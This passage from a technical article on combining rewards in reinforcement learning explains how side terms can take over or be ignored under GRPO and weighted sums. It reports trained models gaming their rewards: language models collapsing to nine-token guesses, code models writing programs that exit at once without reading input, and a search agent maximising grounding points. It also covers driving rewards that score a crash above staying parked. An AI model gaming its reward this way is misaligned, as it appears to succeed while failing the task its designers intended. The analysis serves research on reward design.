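| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 side reward | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |

With the equal sum of the correctness and brevity rewards, the 4B model's answers averaged 9 tokens, just enough for an answer template and a guess, compared with 310 under correctness alone. When the other side reward replaced brevity, nearly every answer became negative.

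The collapsed 4B brevity model still scores above its starting point of 0.076, probably because the untrained model's responses averaged 497 tokens and the cap cut many of them off before they reached an answer.

The collapse even has something to recommend it on a strict reading. A nine-token guess is right about a fifth of the time, so 20.7% of the collapsed model's responses were both correct and short, compared with 11.8% for the correctness-only model. A designer with no use at all for answers over 200 tokens would prefer the collapsed model. (Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct did better still, at 33.2%.)

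Rewarding only responses that were both correct and short did not help with brevity. A long correct answer then gets no reward, so training does not reinforce the long reasoning from which a short correct solution might have developed.

Another run automatically lowered the weight on the side reward once more than half the responses earned it. When the side reward was for brevity, its weight would have reached zero within about twenty steps of that point, leaving correctness as the only reward. The 4B model still finished with nine-token answers and a score of 0.222. It may never have recovered because, once every response was a bare guess, the correctness reward could only reinforce guesses.

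A KL penalty was no better. The models still collapsed at a strength of 0.01 and barely learned at 1.

The results for programming were similar. The main objective was to pass all the tests, and the side reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds. The equal sum cut pass@4 from 0.325 to 0.096 for the 1.7B model and from 0.593 to 0.350 for the 4B model, both below the scores before training. A stricter version required running times under 3 milliseconds for the side reward, which no correct program achieved. Pass@4 then fell to 0.000 for the 1.7B model and 0.108 for the 4B model. The models had learned to write programs that exit at once, for example by printing a constant without reading the input.

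Larger models and a second model family behaved much the same way when the side reward was for negative answers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.926 when trained on correctness alone and 0.075 when trained on the equal sum of the two rewards. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed close to its reference for most of the run, then collapsed to 4.4% correct responses, compared with 70.8% for the reference.

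Rewarding brevity did less damage to some of these models. The 30B model had a cap of 4,096 tokens and earned the side reward for any answer under 512. Its answer length fell to 9 tokens early in training, recovered and then fluctuated, and the model finished at 57.9% correct. Llama-3.1-8B had to stay under 128 tokens, and it learned to reason within that limit when the rewards were summed with equal weights. It got at least 55% of its answers right, compared with 76.6% for the correctness-only run. The damage therefore seems to depend on whether useful reasoning fits under the limit and whether the model learns it during training.

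### Why a small weight did not prevent the takeover

Giving the side reward a small weight does not reliably stop it from taking over. Weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the side reward protected the 4B model from the negative-answer reward, with a score of 0.616 against 0.634 for correctness alone, but failed in the other three settings. Li and colleagues also varied the weight of the negative-answer reward from 0.1 to 0.5 on the 1.7B model. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and 2% to 3% of responses correct, compared with 31% for the reference.

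In these failures, unlike those under the equal sum, training failed to reach a policy that earns a much higher composite reward. Under the equal sum, collapse earns the higher reward: the collapsed 4B brevity model averages 1.21 points (0.207 for correctness and 1.000 for brevity), and the correctness-only model averages 0.70. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, the collapsed model earns about 0.28 and the correctness-only model about 0.47.

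This probably happens because the weight cancels in groups with no correct response, as described in the previous section. Li and colleagues' calculations in the three-action model support this explanation. The table gives the largest side weight, as a fraction of the main weight, at which training still ends at the main-favouring action. These values are for the case where no response can earn both rewards.

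| Success rate ρ | No division (Dr. GRPO) | GRPO, main-favouring action ahead at start | GRPO, side-favouring action ahead at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

Without the division by the standard deviation, the side reward wins when its relative weight exceeds ρ. With the division, it takes a larger side weight to win on easy problems, but almost any side weight is enough on hard ones. At success rates of 0.2 and below, the side-favouring action won from both starting points at every weight tested, down to a thousandth of the main weight. Training sets nearly always include some problems that hard.

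Removing the division might therefore make the 0.9 and 0.1 split work. Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, where it could not be expected to help, so their experiments do not show whether it would help with that split.

### A search agent with five summed rewards

Verma describes a takeover with side terms that a designer might well choose. He trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The main objective was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. The agent also earned points for grounding, which meant using words that appeared in the retrieved passages. It lost points for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed actions. Verma added the five terms together, so the agent could still earn the grounding points and avoid the penalties when its answer was wrong.

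At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding was about 88%, but exact match had dropped to about 19.9%. At step 1,302, the responses exceeded the length limit and training broke down. Verma doubled the limit, but training broke down again at step 1,416. He concluded that the problem was the structure of the reward.

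Verma writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but his figures show about one search per question at step 1,000. One search fits the penalties better, because it is enough to retrieve a passage and reuse its words, and the agent loses points for further searches, even though some questions need two or three.

The pattern is plausible, but Verma's account is much weaker evidence for it than Li and colleagues' controlled comparisons. It appears to rest on a single run, continued with a longer limit after the first breakdown. In a later test, Verma went back to the plain sum after developing a better reward, and the agent did worse but did not collapse. An agent trained on F1 alone did collapse, at around step 600, so there is no stable correctness-only run to compare with. Verma's early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, for which he gives a margin of error of about 16 points.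 Averaging over six datasets of that size would reduce the margin to between 6 and 7 points. The reported drop is 6.9 points, so part of it could be chance if the two figures come from those small sets.

### When doing nothing scores best

Side terms can take over even when all of them are penalties. Suppose a robot needs 150 steps to reach a goal worth 1 point, and it loses 0.01 points for energy use on each step it moves. Each penalty is 1% of the goal reward, but 150 of them add up to 1.5 points, so a successful trip scores −0.5. Standing still scores 0. The best policy is therefore never to move, and a better learning algorithm would just find that policy sooner.

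The robot breaks even at a penalty of 1/150 of a point per step, or about 0.0067. Discounting lowers this threshold, because the penalties start at once and the goal is far away. With γ = 0.99, a point 150 steps ahead is worth 0.22 now, and the break-even penalty falls to about 0.0028.

A penalty below break-even can still teach the robot to stand still. At 0.005 per step, a 150-step trip loses 0.75 and a certain arrival nets 0.25, so the best policy is to go. But an untrained robot that takes 150 steps on every attempt and arrives on one trip in ten averages 0.1 − 0.75 = −0.65. Standing still scores better until three trips in four succeed, and the robot may stop trying before then. The reward is still correct here, unlike at a penalty of 0.01, where standing still is the best policy even for a robot that always arrives.

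Rewards for staying upright can have a similar effect. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked language models to turn descriptions of robot tasks into complete training programs, including the reward. One system they tested was Claude Code, a programming agent, running a model that Anthropic has since superseded. It wrote ten programs to train a four-legged robot called Ant to walk forward, and ten to train a humanoid to do the same. Nine of each ten ran without errors, but none produced a robot that met the success criteria.

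Je-Gal and colleagues inspected some of the failures by hand. In one reward for Ant, the positive terms at each step were

2.0·speed·heading·upright + 0.8·upright + 0.5·heading + 0.4·height

where speed is the forward speed, and the other quantities score the robot's direction and posture. There were also penalties for sideways and vertical movement, jumping and crouching, and a charge of 5 points for ending an attempt early, for example by falling.

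If the direction and posture scores run from 0 to 1, a robot that stands perfectly still earns 1.7 points per step. If it shuffles forward at a speed of 0.3 and the wobbling lowers its heading and upright scores to 0.7, it earns about 1.6 points before any penalties and risks a fall. The first clumsy attempts at walking therefore earn less than standing, although good walking at a speed of 1 would earn 3.7. Much of this shortfall comes from the multiplication. If speed earned 2.0 points per unit on its own, the shuffle would earn about 1.9, more than standing, at least before penalties.

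The humanoid reward had the same structure but heavier penalties, including 8 points for ending early. Je-Gal and colleagues' own system generated the humanoid reward that worked, which added forward speed as a separate term. That system succeeded in nine of ten attempts with Ant and four of ten with the humanoid.

This evidence is only suggestive. Je-Gal and colleagues did not report whether the failed robots stood still, and they did not try fixing only the reward and retraining. Some of the generated programs had other faults, such as confusing the robot's own forward direction with the direction of the course.

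### How close are these tests to ordinary practice?

Li and colleagues call their side rewards synthetic. Nobody would deliberately reward negative answers, although a faulty grader might do so by accident. Rewards for brevity are common, but theirs is unusually harsh. It counts as much as correctness in the equal sum, wrong answers can earn it in full, and its 200-token limit is far below the 310 to 328 tokens that the correctness-only models averaged.

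Published length penalties are often gentler. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the typical form as the accuracy reward minus α·f(length), where α is the weight and f measures length relative to the rest of the group. *DLER* (2025) mentions a simpler type that gives zero reward to any response over a fixed length limit. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), the length term applies only to correct responses, so wrong answers get no reward for being short.

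Even that last type can backfire. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with six responses, three of them correct. Length penalties reduce the correct responses' rewards from 1 to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, while the wrong ones stay at 0. The longest correct response still scores higher than every wrong one, but it is now below the group's mean reward. Its advantage drops from 1 to −0.17, so training makes a correct answer less likely.

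Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of ordinary penalties in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps and compared several length terms. The table shows accuracy and average length on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Before training, the model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens.

| Length term | Step 400 | Step 1,200 |
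|---|---|---|
| Penalty on all answers, weight 0.3 | 86.8%, 3,279 tokens | 68.0%, 561 tokens |
| Bonus for short correct answers plus a 0.01 penalty on wrong ones | 87.8%, 2,879 tokens | 65.8%, 901 tokens |
| Bonus for short correct answers only, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 tokens | 84.4%, 2,255 tokens |
| Bonus for short correct answers only, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 tokens | 59.6%, 591 tokens |

A run with no length term still scored 88.8% at step 1,000, using 4,091 tokens. So the ordinary penalty in the first row did take over, though slowly. At step 400 it looked like an excellent tradeoff, with 41% fewer tokens and accuracy only two points lower. Teams that stop training early may therefore never see the collapse.

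As with the 0.9 and 0.1 split, training in this collapse moved away from a policy that scored better under the reward. The penalty was 0.3 times the response's length divided by the limit of 8,192 tokens. With that penalty subtracted and a small format reward left out, the model's average reward on this benchmark fell from about 0.75 at step 400 to about 0.66 at the end. Cancelled weights are again a likely reason, because the model solves most problems and many of its groups probably contain only correct answers.

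Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to the length signal on wrong answers. All eight of their setups with a continuous signal of that kind collapsed, compared with one of the six others. They also say that a weight as small as 0.01 is enough to cause collapse. Their table does not establish this, because one of the two runs with no such penalty collapsed at about the same time. They explain the collapse by arguing that advantages can grow without limit when lengths become nearly equal, but in a group of n responses a standardised advantage cannot exceed √(n − 1), or about 3.9 for their groups of 16. One printed formula also has the opposite sign from their analysis, so it would give longer wrong answers higher scores.

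GRPO compares sampled responses without ever using the slope of the reward, so an all-or-nothing length limit affects training whenever some responses meet it and others do not. They also argue that such a limit is safe because the reward is flat on either side of it, but Li and colleagues' 200-token limit is a clear counterexample.

Very short responses do not prove that a length term has taken over. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, responses shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO with an outcome reward, because the model had learned to earn that reward without writing out its reasoning.

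Adding a brevity reward to a correctness reward does not always cause collapse. The models that Jiang and colleagues trained on plain sums lost some accuracy but did not collapse, and Nemotron 3 Nano lost none. In the severe cases, the length limit tends to be tighter than the task needs, or the penalty keeps rewarding shorter answers. These cases also tend to involve hundreds of training steps and many groups of answers in which correctness does not vary. Neither Li and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

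## When does a side term have no effect?

A side term can be ignored for several reasons, and increasing its weight fixes only some of them. A larger weight can help when the sampled attempts score differently on the term and the penalty is too small, but it has no effect when every attempt gets the same score on the term.

### Terms that never vary

Suppose a side term adds the same amount C to the reward of every response in a group. The group's mean also rises by C, so each response stays at the same distance from the mean. The standard deviation depends only on those distances, so it stays the same too:

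A_i = ((r_i + C) − (mean(r) + C)) / std(r + C) = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

A side term has no effect on GRPO's advantages when it adds the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) proves this for a side term that settles at a constant value during training. The constant can be any size and can differ between prompts, because GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt. A bonus for attempting a hard problem therefore has no effect if every response to that problem gets the same bonus.

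*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) describes a less obvious case. Suppose every response in a group earns a bonus if at least one of them is correct. A policy that tries varied approaches would earn this bonus more often, so the bonus can change which policy is best. But every response in the group receives the same amount, so the bonus cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, whatever its weight.

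A constant added at every step can affect training, because attempts can vary in length. In Humanoid, a standard test task in which a simulated robot learns to walk, the robot earns 5 points for each step it stays upright. It collects about 500 points if it falls after 100 steps and 5,000 if it lasts the full 1,000.

In the same task, a bug did make a side term constant. The reward includes a small penalty for large contact forces, but according to the documentation for Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, this penalty is always 0 in version 4. Earlier versions had a similar fault when they ran on a newer release of MuJoCo, the physics simulator. *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* (pratikac, 2019) reported the fault for a four-legged robot that was plainly touching the ground, and another user confirmed it for Humanoid. *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* (JamesKCS, 2022) reported that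 the four-legged robot's forces were still zero over 10 million random steps.

Version 5 calculates the penalty correctly. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, hundreds if not thousands of papers have used this family of tasks. Not all of them used the affected robots and versions, but in those that did, the agents were trained without a penalty that was in the published formula.

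### Satisfied or never achieved

A working term can also stop varying, either because every response satisfies it or because none does. If a response satisfies the term with probability p, the chance that all G responses in a group get the same score is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

Mahrooghi and colleagues use this formula for correctness, but it works for any score that is either 0 or 1. With 16 responses, the chance that all of them get the same score is 85% whether p is 0.99 or 0.01. The term has no effect equally often in both cases, but the consequences are very different.

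At 99% compliance, the model has already learned the behaviour. If it starts to lose it, some groups will contain a violation and the term will affect training again. If nothing else varies within a group, a single violation among 16 responses gets an advantage of −3.87, whatever the term's weight. A satisfied term is therefore not necessarily being ignored, since it may have taught the behaviour earlier and may still be preventing its loss.

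If only 1% of attempts succeed on the side term, there is little for training to reinforce, and if none succeed, there is nothing. Increasing the term's weight doesn't help when none succeed, because every attempt still gets the same score on that term. The designer has to make some attempts succeed first, for example by giving partial credit or by training on demonstrations.

Saturation usually refers to the satisfied case. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure it as the average score's position between the lowest and highest possible scores:

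s = (average − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

A term that is never achieved has s = 0, and one that is always satisfied has s = 1. The proof above shows that neither changes any advantage, because each adds the same constant to every response's total reward. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, write that a format reward can saturate early, dominate the total reward and dilute the accuracy reward. This concern is reasonable only while some responses still fail the format check.

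Wang and colleagues address this nearly saturated stage by standardising each term separately and multiplying its weight by (1 − s)^γ. Here γ sets the strength of the correction and is not the discount factor. With γ = 0.75, a term at 95% of its range keeps about 11% of its weight, and a term at 50% keeps 59%.

They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. The model averaged 47.8% on four mathematics benchmarks before training. GDPO reduced this to 42.6%, while their method raised it to 49.9%. Responses shrank from 2,212 tokens to 487 with GDPO and to 856 with their method.

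The method deliberately moves a satisfied term towards neglect, so the behaviour could slip. In 15 other comparisons with GDPO, more responses exceeded the length limit in 10, although the rate never rose above 1.7%. (Some methods that replace weights with limits also reduce a penalty to zero once the model meets the limit.)

### When the main reward varies much more

A side term that varies can still have too little influence, because its effective weight depends on how much it varies relative to the other terms. This may have happened in the tool-calling experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the smaller model used the correct format 76% of the time after standard GRPO but 0% when the division by the standard deviation was removed. The 0% is an average over five runs, so all five must have failed to learn the format.

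Removing the division changes how much each group counts. For example, the four responses in one group might differ only in format, with only one earning the 1 point for correct formatting. The four in another group might differ only in correctness, with two scoring the minimum of −3 and two scoring the maximum of 3.

| Advantage | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly formatted response, first group | +1.73 | +0.75 |
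| Correct response, second group | +1.00 | +3.00 |

The format example gets the larger advantage with the division, but only a quarter of the correctness example's advantage without it. Useful format examples were probably also scarce, since only about 18% of groups of four would contain a correctly formatted response at the untrained model's benchmark rate of 4.74%.

The experiment shows that the division mattered, since the runs were otherwise set up alike, but it does not show that a weak format signal caused the failure. Liu and colleagues blame unstable training. However, the failure was confined to the format, since the correctness reward ended higher than with standard GRPO and benchmark accuracy was almost the same.

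A weak signal would explain why the format failed to improve, but not the fall from 4.74% to zero. Something else must have pushed the format down, perhaps the correctness reward itself. A run on correctness alone would test this and also show whether the result counts as neglect. A second run could leave out the division and multiply the format weight by about seven, which would restore the balance in the table. If the model then learned the format, the weak signal would be the likely cause.

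### Rare and distant harms

Some penalties are for events that rarely occur in training. Suppose a run lasts 500 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, for a total of 512,000 responses. If a harmful action occurs once in a million responses, there is a 60% chance that the run never samples it, in which case the penalty has no effect, however large it is.

Designers often set a very large penalty on a rare event to make up for its rarity, but under GRPO, raising the penalty beyond a certain point doesn't make training discourage the action more strongly. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which limits the advantage. In a group of 16 where one response is harmful, a penalty of 100 and a penalty of 1,000,000 both give that response an advantage of about −3.87, even though the larger penalty lowers the average reward by one point when the event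 has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring.

The large penalty also interferes with the main objective. Suppose half of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1 point, and one of the correct ones incurs the penalty of 100. The other seven correct responses get an advantage of 0.28 and the wrong ones get 0.24, so the model learns almost nothing about correctness from this group.

Discounting can make a late penalty negligible. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) documents the rewards used in ten papers on self-driving cars. One of these systems, CIRL, makes a decision every tenth of a second and has a discount factor of 0.9. It loses 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian and gains points at each step according to its speed in kilometres per hour.

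A crash five seconds away is 50 steps ahead, so its penalty counts as 100 × 0.9^50, or about half a point. Driving at 60 km/h earns 60 points on the current step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same penalty would count as about 60 points. A crash also ends the trip and the speed reward, but discounting shrinks that loss by the same factor. Discounting matters most when the car has to act early to avoid the crash. If it can still do so in the last second, the penalty counts for much more because it is closer.

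### Penalties too small to change the best choice

Even if the learner samples every event and discounts nothing, a penalty can be too small to affect which policy is best. Knox and colleagues test for this by asking how often a car could crash before the reward function would rate driving no better than staying parked. The test compares three outcomes: a trip that succeeds, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that never moves. If G is the total reward for an outcome, the two choices are equally good when the probability of success p satisfies

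G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

which gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

This value of p is the indifference point. At any higher success rate, the reward function favours driving.

One of the rewards they examined was for crossing an intersection. The car gains 1 point for arriving, loses 10 for a collision and loses 0.01 at every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit. The totals are:

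- **Success:** 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- **Crash halfway:** −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- **Parked:** −100 × 0.01 = −1

The indifference point is therefore (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835. The reward function favours driving even if the car crashes on 16% of its attempts. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so this means one collision every 0.11 km.

The result does not depend much on the penalty for waiting. If a parked car scored 0 instead of −1, the figure would still be only about 0.26 km.

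Nine of the ten reward functions could be tested, and seven of them gave a trip with a crash a higher score than staying parked, so no crash rate would make parking the better choice. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply.) In the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the car gains 1 point per metre. According to Knox and colleagues, total collision damage subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car regains by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. A 1 km trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 501, compared with 0 for a parked car.

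Under the other two reward functions, parking scored higher than a certain crash, but driving could still score higher than parking with far too many crashes. Under the stricter one, driving and parking scored equally at about 1 km per collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, which implies about 2,000 km per collision for those drivers. For driving to score higher than parking only when it is at least as safe as even those drivers, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of roughly 180,000 points instead of 10.

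Despite these results, the trained cars may have avoided collisions, because a crash usually ends the trip and the car loses the points it would have earned on the rest of the route. In the CARLA example, a completed trip scores 1,003, about twice as much as the one that ends in a crash. The lost distance, rather than the penalty, therefore gives a car that can drive safely a reason to do so. The totals rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they leave out discounting.

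A small collision penalty can be practical because, with a realistically large one, a policy that still crashes often early in training may learn to stay parked, like the robot in the previous section that stops moving. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value. The teams they surveyed seem to have chosen their penalties by experiment, since all eight that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned behaviour looked satisfactory.

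The same test works for a language model that can decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 0.1. The indifference point is 0.1/1.1, so the best policy is to guess whenever the chance of being right is above about 9%. To make declining the better choice whenever that chance is below 90%, the penalty for a wrong answer would have to be 9 points.

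### Why neglect is easy to miss

Takeover lowers the main score, which engineers usually watch most closely, but neglect can leave that score unchanged or even improve it. In Liu and colleagues' runs without the division, tool-calling accuracy looked normal, and the failure appeared only in the separate measurement of format.

The total reward is no more helpful, because a small term barely changes it. Even a log of the separate terms can be wrong. The Farama Foundation reports that before version 5 of its simulated robot tasks, the log entry for the control cost (a penalty for large movements) sometimes contained the contact cost instead.

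A useful check is to record each side term's average score and the share of groups in which that score varies. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines this share for the reward as a whole, but the calculation works equally well for one term. When the share is low, a high average suggests that the model satisfies the term, and an average near the minimum suggests that it never does. Finding out whether the term caused the behaviour still requires a comparison run without it.

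A clean test record is weak evidence about rare harms. If a model takes no harmful actions in 300 independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at the 95% confidence level), or 10,000 harmful actions in a million uses.

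## How sharply does behaviour change as the weight is varied?

Behaviour often stays almost the same over a wide range of weights and then changes abruptly. A designer who halves a weight and sees no difference may conclude that the weight does not matter, even though halving it again would change the outcome. Part of the explanation is geometric and would hold even for a learning algorithm that always found the best policy.

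### Three policies and one weight

Suppose a model can learn only three policies, which give thorough, balanced or terse answers. Their average scores on the main objective and the side term are (10, 0), (6, 5) and (0, 10). With a weight of w on the side term, their totals are 10, 6 + 5w and 10w. The thorough policy has the highest total when w is below 0.8, the balanced policy when w is between 0.8 and 1.2, and the terse policy when w is above 1.2.

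Now suppose the balanced policy is slightly worse at the task and scores (4, 5). It beats the thorough policy only when w is above 1.2 and the terse one only when w is below 0.8, so no weight makes it the best of the three. Behaviour therefore jumps from thorough to terse as w passes 1.

| Weight | Thorough (10, 0) | Terse (0, 10) | Balanced (6, 5) | Balanced (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
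| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 11 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 15 | 13.5 | 11.5 |

Finer tuning does not help in the second case, because a weight of 0.99 gives a side score of 0 and a weight of 1.01 gives a main score of 0.

The direction of change is more predictable than its size. Suppose policy A is best at weight w and policy B is best at a larger weight w′. Then A scores at least as well as B at w, and B scores at least as well as A at w′. Adding these two inequalities gives (w′ − w)·(side_B − side_A) ≥ 0, so a larger weight cannot lower the side score of the best policy. If a sweep of weights breaks this rule, the measurements are noisy or some runs did not find the best policy.

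### What a weighted sum can reach

The (4, 5) policy is on the Pareto front because neither of the other two beats it on one objective without being worse on the other. But it is not on the convex hull, which *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines as the set of policies that maximise the weighted sum for some choice of weights. On a graph of main score against side score, the hull is the outer edge and (4, 5) lies inside it, so no choice of weights makes it the best policy.

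*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine owner choosing among three sites. Two are each rich in a different mineral, and the third has some of both but less overall. The owner may reasonably prefer the third site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients, yet there may be no pair of prices at which it earns the most. In that case, a weighted sum of the two minerals cannot express the owner's preference.

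Mixing policies fills in the dent. If the model chooses at random between a thorough and a terse answer on each attempt, with equal probability, its average scores are (5, 5), which beats (4, 5) on the main objective and equals it on the side term. The survey proves that mixtures of policies on the hull can always match or beat a policy that lies behind it. But a mixture may not be acceptable, because half of its answers are thorough and half are terse, rather than all being moderately short. The survey gives the example of medical treatment, where deciding by coin toss may be inappropriate.

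Mixing policies also does not give the weight finer control. At w = 1, every mixture of the thorough and terse policies scores 10, so the reward does not favour any particular mixture. At any other weight, one of the two pure policies scores highest. To get the even mixture, the designer has to use something other than the weight, such as a required side score of at least 5.

Real problems have far more than three policies, which can make the jumps smaller. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, study problems with finitely many states and actions, where policies are judged by long-run averages. They prove that the achievable scores form a solid with flat faces and no dents. Each corner is a deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in a given state, and the policies at neighbouring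 corners differ in only one state. In their example, a sensor decides when to transmit its readings, and each corner of the front is a policy with a different threshold for transmitting. As the penalty for transmitting increases, the best threshold therefore moves one step at a time.

A change in one state can still have large effects if it sends a robot down a different corridor. To reach a point between two corners, a policy must choose randomly between their actions in that state. Suppose the first corner's policy is in the state 20% of the time and the second's is there 60% of the time. By Luo and Pappas' formula, a policy that scores halfway between them takes the first policy's action on a quarter of its visits to the state, rather than half.

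### A length reward that hardly responded to its weight

The geometry describes the best policy at each weight, but training may not find it. In Li and colleagues' sweep, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 led to the same collapse, even at weights where a much better policy existed. The only way to see how behaviour responds is therefore to vary the weight in real training runs.

Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a second reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across runs, the weight on correctness was always 1, and the weight on length was 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. They repeated the runs with a length reward that only correct answers could earn. The table shows the share of answers over the limit on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. Before training, the share was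 85.6%.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, correct answers only | GDPO, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

With the ordinary length reward, halving the weight changed almost nothing. The share of long answers fell slightly between 0.75 and 0.5, which should not happen if every run finds the best policy. This drop is probably noise, since the difference for GRPO is about one answer out of 480 (16 samples for each of 30 problems). The share rose more clearly at 0.25, but this reversed only a few points of a reduction of more than 80 points. As the weight fell from 1 to 0.25, accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3% for GRPO and from 53.1% to 54.7% for GDPO.

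Liu and colleagues explain that length is much easier to learn than correctness, so a moderate change in weight cannot make up for the difference. A rough calculation suggests that all four length weights were also high enough to make shorter answers worth the lost accuracy. Compared with the untrained model, GRPO with equal weights reduced long answers by 83.5 percentage points and accuracy by 5.2 points. That trade raises the total reward whenever the length weight exceeds 0.052/0.835, or about 0.06. The proper baseline would be a model trained on correctness alone, which may be more accurate than the untrained model, but if it wrote as many long answers, it would need an accuracy of about 71% to raise the break-even weight to 0.25. A sweep that continued down to 0.05 or 0.02 might have found the sharp change.

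The training curves, which Liu and colleagues published for a smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with equal weights, suggest another reason. Both methods reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 of the 500 steps, while correctness dropped and then began to recover. Once all the answers to a problem are under the limit, the length reward no longer affects the update, so its weight matters mainly in the first fifth of training. Correctness kept improving to the end with GDPO but began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO. GRPO's longest answers in each batch also grew sharply, even though its average length score was still nearly perfect.

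Changing the weight had a larger effect in the version that rewarded short answers only when they were correct. Liu and colleagues describe the effect as steady, which is true of GRPO. For GDPO on AIME, however, nearly all of the change came between weights of 1 and 0.75, and reducing the weight by another two thirds added less than one point.

### Weights for a simulated arm

In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained over 500 policies to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In their most detailed test, the arm faces four coloured buttons and has four seconds to press the one that matches a colour on a display. The reward has a bonus for pressing the correct button and penalties for the fingertip's distance from it and for effort. They varied one weight at a time from a baseline of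 8 for the bonus and 1 for each penalty.

The effect of the bonus changed sharply between weights of 0.25 and 0.5. At weights of 0 and 0.25, the arm usually approached the button but failed to press it. Without the effort penalty, every weight tested from 0.5 to 100 gave a 100% success rate. Larger weights only slowed learning, which took 12 million steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at 100. Varying the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 made hardly any difference without the effort penalty.

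The results were different for effort, for which Selder and colleagues tested four formulas with weights from 0.05 to 20. Depending on the formula, success tended to fall from a weight of about 2 upwards. Above 10, three of the four formulas stopped the arm from doing the task or left it pressing only the nearest button. An excessive weight kept the arm still under one formula and made it rise without bending under another. The formula that penalised only the squared muscle signals was the least sensitive to the weight.

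This pattern makes sense if relative weights matter mainly when two terms conflict. The arm cannot press a button without getting close to it, so the bonus and the distance penalty mostly favour the same movements, and their relative weights matter little. But every movement takes effort, so a large enough effort weight makes resting the best policy.

How often the arm can collect a bonus also matters. In a second task, the fingertip follows a moving target and earns the bonus at every moment it is inside the target. A weight of 8 made tracking worse, while weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well. Because the arm can collect this bonus many times in one attempt, a weight of 8 can add much more reward than it does for a single button press.

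### Searching over several weights

Selder and colleagues conclude that designers can choose from a fairly wide range of weights. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an experiment at the games company Ubisoft, reported in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to reach a goal in a small arena while meeting up to three requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. Each requirement had its own penalty, for which they tried seven weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

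| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

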